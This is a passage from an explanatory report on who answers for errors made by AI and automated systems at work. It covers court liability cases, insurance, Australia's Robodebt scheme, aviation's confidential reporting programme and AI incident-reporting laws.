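Vasquez was at fault, as an operator in a moral crumple zone can be, but blaming only Vasquez overlooks Uber's role. Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a mostly reliable system for hours, which people do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed. Punishing Vasquez did not change that job for the next operator.

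Office work can produce the same pattern without a crash. If the claims handler has to approve 40 letters an hour, disciplining them for the flood letter leaves the quota and the supplier's old list in place. Amazon attributed its December outage to "user error", which raises a similar question because the engineer's permissions were broader than Amazon had intended.

People who use automation may also feel less responsible than they should. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision-support software can diminish users' sense of moral agency, an effect she has called a moral buffer. The same person can experience both this buffer, which lets them relax before an error, and the crumple zone afterwards, when others look for someone to blame.

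The usual reply to Elish is that someone has to be responsible for the result. If control is divided among a supplier, a data team, a manager and a reviewer, each can blame the others, and the customer with the flooded house doesn't get paid. Naming a responsible person gives the customer somebody to complain to and gives at least one person a reason to look for problems.

The two positions are compatible if ownership comes with control. Someone who owns an AI system needs to be able to see its errors, change how people use it and stop it. The insurer's head of claims, who sets the quota and can suspend the tool, fits that description much better than the handler does. The handler can still fairly answer for checks that were possible in 90 seconds, such as noticing the wrong customer's name on the letter.

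Professional duties are an exception to this way of dividing responsibility. A lawyer who doesn't have time to read the cases a brief cites still must not file it, because the lawyer can ask for an extension or leave a case out, while a claims handler usually has no such choice.

### How liability reaches the organisation

Courts have given little weight to the idea that an AI system is answerable for its own actions. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

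In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees that brought the total to C$812.02. The tribunal had to find that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an inaccurate statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

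The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was less accurate than another.

This was a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts, and it does not make companies liable for every AI error. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company with records of regular tests might have had a better defence. Negligence law can therefore encourage checking in a way that automatic liability does not, because evidence of a good check reduces what the firm may owe.

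Employers can also be liable under discrimination law. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US government claim that its software had automatically rejected older applicants. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let his case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

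Suppliers have a stronger defence if they warned people not to rely on the output. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned about errors, so a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, and partly because the journalist had not believed it. A warning can therefore reduce the supplier's liability without making the output more accurate, and it leaves the checking to the user.

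The European Union has moved the other way for physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss, so an invented citation or a wrongly refused loan normally falls outside it.

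### Contracts and insurance

An organisation's contract determines how much of the loss it can recover from its supplier. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users required them to evaluate output for accuracy before relying on it, and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. Business customers can negotiate different terms, but limits tied to annual fees are common in software contracts.

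Suppose the insurer pays its supplier $200,000 a year, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to that amount. The old list of clauses leads to 500 wrong refusals, which cost the insurer an average of $10,000 each to put right, or $5 million in total. The supplier could have prevented the error most cheaply, but the insurer can recover at most 4 per cent of the loss from it.

Suppliers have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. They may have thousands of customers and cannot see which use a drafting tool for party invitations and which use it to refuse insurance claims. A customer who accepts the limit can still ask for terms that help prevent errors, such as notice before the supplier changes the model or the data behind it.

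Firms often expect their own insurance to cover the remainder, but that cover has become less certain. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities linked to AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

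New standard clauses from Verisk, which writes policy wordings that many US insurers adopt, also became available in January 2026. These optional clauses let an insurer exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. A consulting firm that delivered invented citations would claim on its professional liability policy instead, so Verisk's clauses would matter less to it than an exclusion as broad as WR Berkley's.

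Insurers can absorb one very large claim more easily than thousands of related ones at once. Car insurance works because drivers mostly crash independently. If 10,000 firms use the same model and it starts misreading the same kind of document, all of them may claim in the same month. Shared errors therefore make AI harder to insure, just as they weaken checks by a second AI system.

Insurance exclusions for AI give firms mixed incentives. A firm that has to pay for its own AI errors has more reason to prevent them. But if any AI involvement can void its policy, the firm also has a reason not to record where staff used AI, and reviewers need those records. The broadest exclusions may be hard to apply now that ordinary office software has AI built in.

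Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays when a system performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent when the insurer assessed it to 85 per cent later, the policy might pay, but a single mistake would not be enough. Before such a policy can be sold, somebody has to measure the system's error rate, which many firms have never done.

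### Does liability prevent errors or pay for them?

Liability should make a firm more careful if the amount it expects to pay exceeds the cost of prevention. But few people claim, which weakens this incentive. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 1,000 customers the wrong advice that Moffatt received, and each loses C$650, for a total of C$650,000. If one customer in 100 goes to a tribunal and wins C$812, the airline pays C$8,120, which is less than a careful test of the chatbot might cost. Class actions and regulators can narrow the gap between the harm and the payout, but they tend to pursue large or conspicuous losses.

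Moffatt's complaint may have done more than his award to get Air Canada to correct its chatbot. About a year before the ruling, an airline representative admitted to him that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update it.

Medicine offers the best evidence, because doctors have faced lawsuits for decades and US states have changed their malpractice rules at different times. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020). Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued, and five found limited evidence of one. By contrast, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) that preventable harm in hospitals rose after several states capped malpractice damages.

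Liability could still have a modest effect despite both findings, because most hospital deaths have nothing to do with negligence and death rates are too crude to reveal it. The threat of being sued is also weaker than doctors tend to believe. A study of New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim, and insurance usually paid when they won.

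AI errors in office work differ from surgical errors in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. A saved draft and a log of queries make an invented source easier to trace than a surgeon's mistake. But someone rejected by a screening tool may never learn that the tool made an error, and so would not know to sue.

Even a large liability affects the reviewer only indirectly, because the firm pays, while the reviewer decides whether to check based on what they personally stand to gain or lose. A firm facing a $5 million bill can prevent errors by cutting the quota from 40 letters an hour to ten, buying better tests or no longer using the tool. It can also add a disclaimer, buy insurance or discipline the handler, but these change who bears the loss and leave the next flood letter as likely to be wrong.

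## Reporting errors and the authority to stop

If the insurer's claims handler had spotted the wrongly refused flood claim and corrected the letter, that would have protected one customer. Colleagues would still have approved the same mistake in other letters until someone reported it to a person who could replace the supplier's old list of clauses or suspend the system, and that person did so.

People can pass on what they find in several ways, or stop the system themselves:

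| Route | Who learns of the error | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a concern internally | A manager, help desk or legal team | Getting a fault fixed quickly | The recipient may have reasons not to act |
| Confidential near-miss reporting | A body that conceals who reported and has no power to punish them | Learning from mistakes, including those that did no harm | The body usually cannot order a change |
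| Mandatory incident reporting | A regulator | Revealing serious harm that an organisation might prefer to hide | It usually starts after the harm, and covers only what the law defines |
| Whistleblowing | A regulator, the police, parliament or the press, or a special internal channel | Exposing wrongdoing that managers hide or ignore | The whistleblower risks their career |
| Authority to halt | The person with the authority already knows | Preventing more harm while others investigate | That person may lack information, or lose by stopping |

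Having a way to report an error does not guarantee that anyone will investigate it. The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended* (2026) describes a whistleblower's allegation that staff at the accounting firm had misused confidential information to bid for audit contracts. KPMG treated the allegation mainly as an "employment matter" and paid too little attention to whether it was true.

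### How Robodebt created false debts

Many people found and reported the error in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the government took over four years to abandon the method. The Department of Human Services used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments. It was simple automation, not modern AI, and its central error was a rule that people had chosen. The scheme is also part of the background to the Deloitte Australia report. Deloitte's staff used AI to shorten a summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, the case in which the Federal Court declared that Robodebt's method could not prove a debt.

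The law based welfare payments on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for the year or for a period of employment. When the total did not match what someone had declared, the department asked them to explain. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the total, the software spread it evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly declares no income during the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. To simplify the real rules, suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The software would calculate:

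- average income: A$13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight
- supposed overpayment: (A$500 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$200 a fortnight
- supposed debt: A$200 × 13 = A$2,600.

A 10 per cent penalty would bring the demand to A$2,860, although she owed nothing. Recalculating the debt would not reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct but relies on a false assumption that her earnings were steady.

The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The first stage covered 866,857 possible overpayments. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by examining the file, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking employers for details. At that rate the first stage would have taken 43 years, so the savings depended on replacing most of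 this work with averaging.

### Who knew

In late 2014 lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) also describes an analysis by the Department of Human Services that year, in which just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but the department had evidence before the scheme began that the method was unreliable.

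In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. Cabinet approved the version it received in March, which did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

Two inquiries disagree about who was to blame. The Royal Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had deliberately misled Cabinet, and that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent. It also found that Morrison had failed to ask an obvious question and so allowed Cabinet to be misled.

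The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) then examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of that department, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It reasoned that Morrison, who had 51 proposals from his portfolio in that budget, could rely on his officials' advice. Corruption is a narrower question than poor management, and the commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms.

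Junior staff reported the error too. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to colleagues that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A year later she wrote directly to Campbell. Another former employee told the Royal Commission that whenever staff raised concerns, managers replied that "the system was working as intended" (The QLDR, *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*).

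### Why the scheme continued

Some warnings never reached the people in charge. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of people did not respond to the department, which meant the software would probably average most people's income. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for Campbell but did not send it. In 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department did not have it finalised. Riotact reports that one of the department's former lawyers testified that "no one wanted to give her bad news", referring to Campbell, who by then was running Social Services.

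Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging people's income could not prove them. The Department of Human Services recalculated those debts, did not appeal, and went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. One of the members was Terry Carney, the scholar whose article Deloitte's report later cited under a false title.

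The Ombudsman began investigating in January 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed the advice over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman relied on the departments' assurances and reported in April that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years, which made the scheme harder to challenge.

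None of these people could stop the scheme. Taylor could only report it, the tribunal could only cancel one debt at a time, and the Ombudsman could only make recommendations. Ministers and department heads had more power, but they had promised the savings. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, believed that Cabinet's decision on the scheme required him to keep its main features.

The department paused part of the scheme from February to August 2017, suspending averaging for people who had received a letter but had not completed a review. It made the system easier to use, added a manual step before averaging and gave the scheme a new name, but it kept averaging. A condition for restarting, such as a written opinion from an independent lawyer, would have forced officials to deal with the main fault.

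In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

### What carries over to AI

Anyone could reproduce Robodebt's error with a calculator, but an AI system may give an employee a wrong answer and then answer correctly when a manager tries the same question. This makes the employee's report easy to dismiss, so staff who report an AI error need to save the input and output and record the system's version.

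Delay in answering a concern does more damage when software makes decisions in bulk, whether or not it uses AI. In September 2016 Human Services began sending 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff used to review in a year. At that rate, 80,000 more letters would go out during a four-week wait for a reply.

Staff may lack the power to correct a wrong result. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes a November report by Australia's Centre for Public Integrity on automated government decisions. One tool that sets older people's level of home care often underestimated their needs, and the assessors using it were not allowed to correct its results.

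### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. The shuttles returned safely, so engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, they followed their procedures and did not hide the problem, but their idea of what was normal had changed.

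Some of Robodebt fits this description. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that staff had long used averaging as a last resort, after a search for better evidence had failed. Two of the scheme's designers, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, sincerely believed that the automated version was no different in principle, and the Royal Commission accepted this too. But the new scheme made this rare exception the standard method, using averaging instead of a search.

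Vaughan's idea helps explain what the scheme's designers believed, but it fits the rest of the case badly. Lawyers objected before the scheme started, and there was no run of apparent successes to reassure them. Officials also removed the word "averaging" from the Cabinet proposal and misled the Ombudsman. Her idea does not explain this deception, since the engineers she studied discussed the damaged seals openly.

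If standards have slipped gradually, someone can compare current practice with the original rule, but if managers are hiding a problem, staff need a way to report it to someone other than those managers.

Checks on AI output could slip in the way Vaughan describes. A team might open every source at first, then only a few, and eventually none, because it has found no errors. But the fewer sources the team opens, the fewer errors it can find, so finding none becomes weaker evidence that the work is sound.

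### How aviation protects people who report

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report a mistake or hazard even if nobody was hurt. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how it protects them:

1. The report goes to the space agency NASA, which does not punish pilots.
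2. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the sender, as proof of the report, and keeps no copy.
3. NASA deletes other details that could identify anyone involved, and passes urgent hazards to the FAA.
4. The FAA does not use the report to take action against anyone.

These protections do not cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still act on a violation it learns about from another source. It can record that the violation occurred, but it imposes no fine or licence suspension if the violation was accidental, the incident does not reveal a lack of competence, and the person had no violation in the previous five years. The person must also have reported the violation to NASA within 10 days of committing it, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

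Evidence from Europe suggests that this kind of protection affects how much people report. Christensen (2007), in a presentation for Denmark's aviation regulator, said that a freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of reports in 1997, and that there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In 2001 Denmark made reporting mandatory, but also confidential and free from punishment. Dekker and Laursen write that reports rose greatly in every system that moved to confidentiality, and fell sharply or stopped when courts threatened to expose the people who made them.

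These are mostly before-and-after comparisons, and Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so their effects cannot be separated there. More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. FlightGlobal reported that European air traffic safety had improved in the years after two serious accidents in 2001 and 2002, although the rate of incident reporting had not. Confidential reporting gives a regulator more to learn from, but it is only one of several ways to make flying safer.

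An office would struggle to copy the American system on its own. In a team of five, colleagues can often guess who sent an anonymous report, and the AI system's logs may identify the person. An industry body could take on NASA's role by collecting reports from many firms and publishing the patterns it finds.

There is little good survey evidence on whether staff feel safe reporting AI errors. Surveys about hiding AI use do not measure this, but they are relevant because someone who has hidden their use of AI would have to admit it to report an error. A firm could learn more by comparing staff reports with an audit. If a random sample suggests that 100 of last quarter's 10,000 documents contained an AI error, and staff reported five, most errors are going either unnoticed or unreported. The firm could find out which by asking the people who handled the faulty documents, without threatening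 to discipline them.

### Reporting duties and protections for AI

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to regulators. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread cases. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must also report serious incidents. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

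These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but if the rules for high-risk systems are postponed as proposed, the duties would apply to little until December 2027. The Act also extends the EU's existing protection against retaliation to people who report breaches of the Act.

The Act treats reclaiming welfare payments as a high-risk use, but it probably would not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. In September 2026, Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would cover automated government decisions more broadly. Agencies would have to tell people when a decision was automated, explain its basis and guarantee a right to review. Parliament was still considering the bill in November.

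California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

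The two state laws would do little for the claims handler, who does not work for an AI developer and has not found a catastrophic risk. They also do not require anyone to report an invented source in a consulting report. For most AI errors in office work, staff depend on their employer's reporting system and on general employment and whistleblower law.

### Learning and deterrence

Organisations learn more if people can admit mistakes without fear, but people may take less care if admitting a mistake removes every consequence. Someone who discovers their own unnoticed error and thinks only of their own interests will report it if

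penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding it

If someone who hides an error has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered and would lose $10,000 if they were, reporting it has to cost them less than $500 to be the better choice financially. Doubling both penalties would not make reporting more attractive. The organisation has to reduce the penalty for people who report errors, increase it for people who hide them, or discover more errors itself.

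The FAA's rule lowers the penalty for pilots who report their mistakes but keeps some deterrence, because it excludes deliberate violations and people with a recent record. It also gives pilots a reason to review their own flights, since they can report only the mistakes they notice. Some judges have taken a similar approach to invented citations, suggesting they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open sooner.

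Robodebt shows how fear of blame can prolong an error. In 2018 Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, asked the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, whether the scheme was lawful. Musolino assured her it was. The Royal Commission concluded that Musolino had no reasonable basis for that assurance, and that honest advice would have raised the question of why she had not given it in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

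Organisations can protect people who make honest mistakes without protecting people who deceive. Yet even investigators sometimes have to give up the chance to punish someone in order to get information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had too little evidence to refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions that witnesses made to it are not admissible in criminal proceedings.

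Managers who receive reports also need a reason to act on them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that a department that leaves legal advice in draft must record that decision and its reasons within three months. An organisation could apply a similar rule to reports of AI errors, with a much shorter deadline. The manager would have to fix the system, suspend it, or sign a statement explaining why it should keep running.
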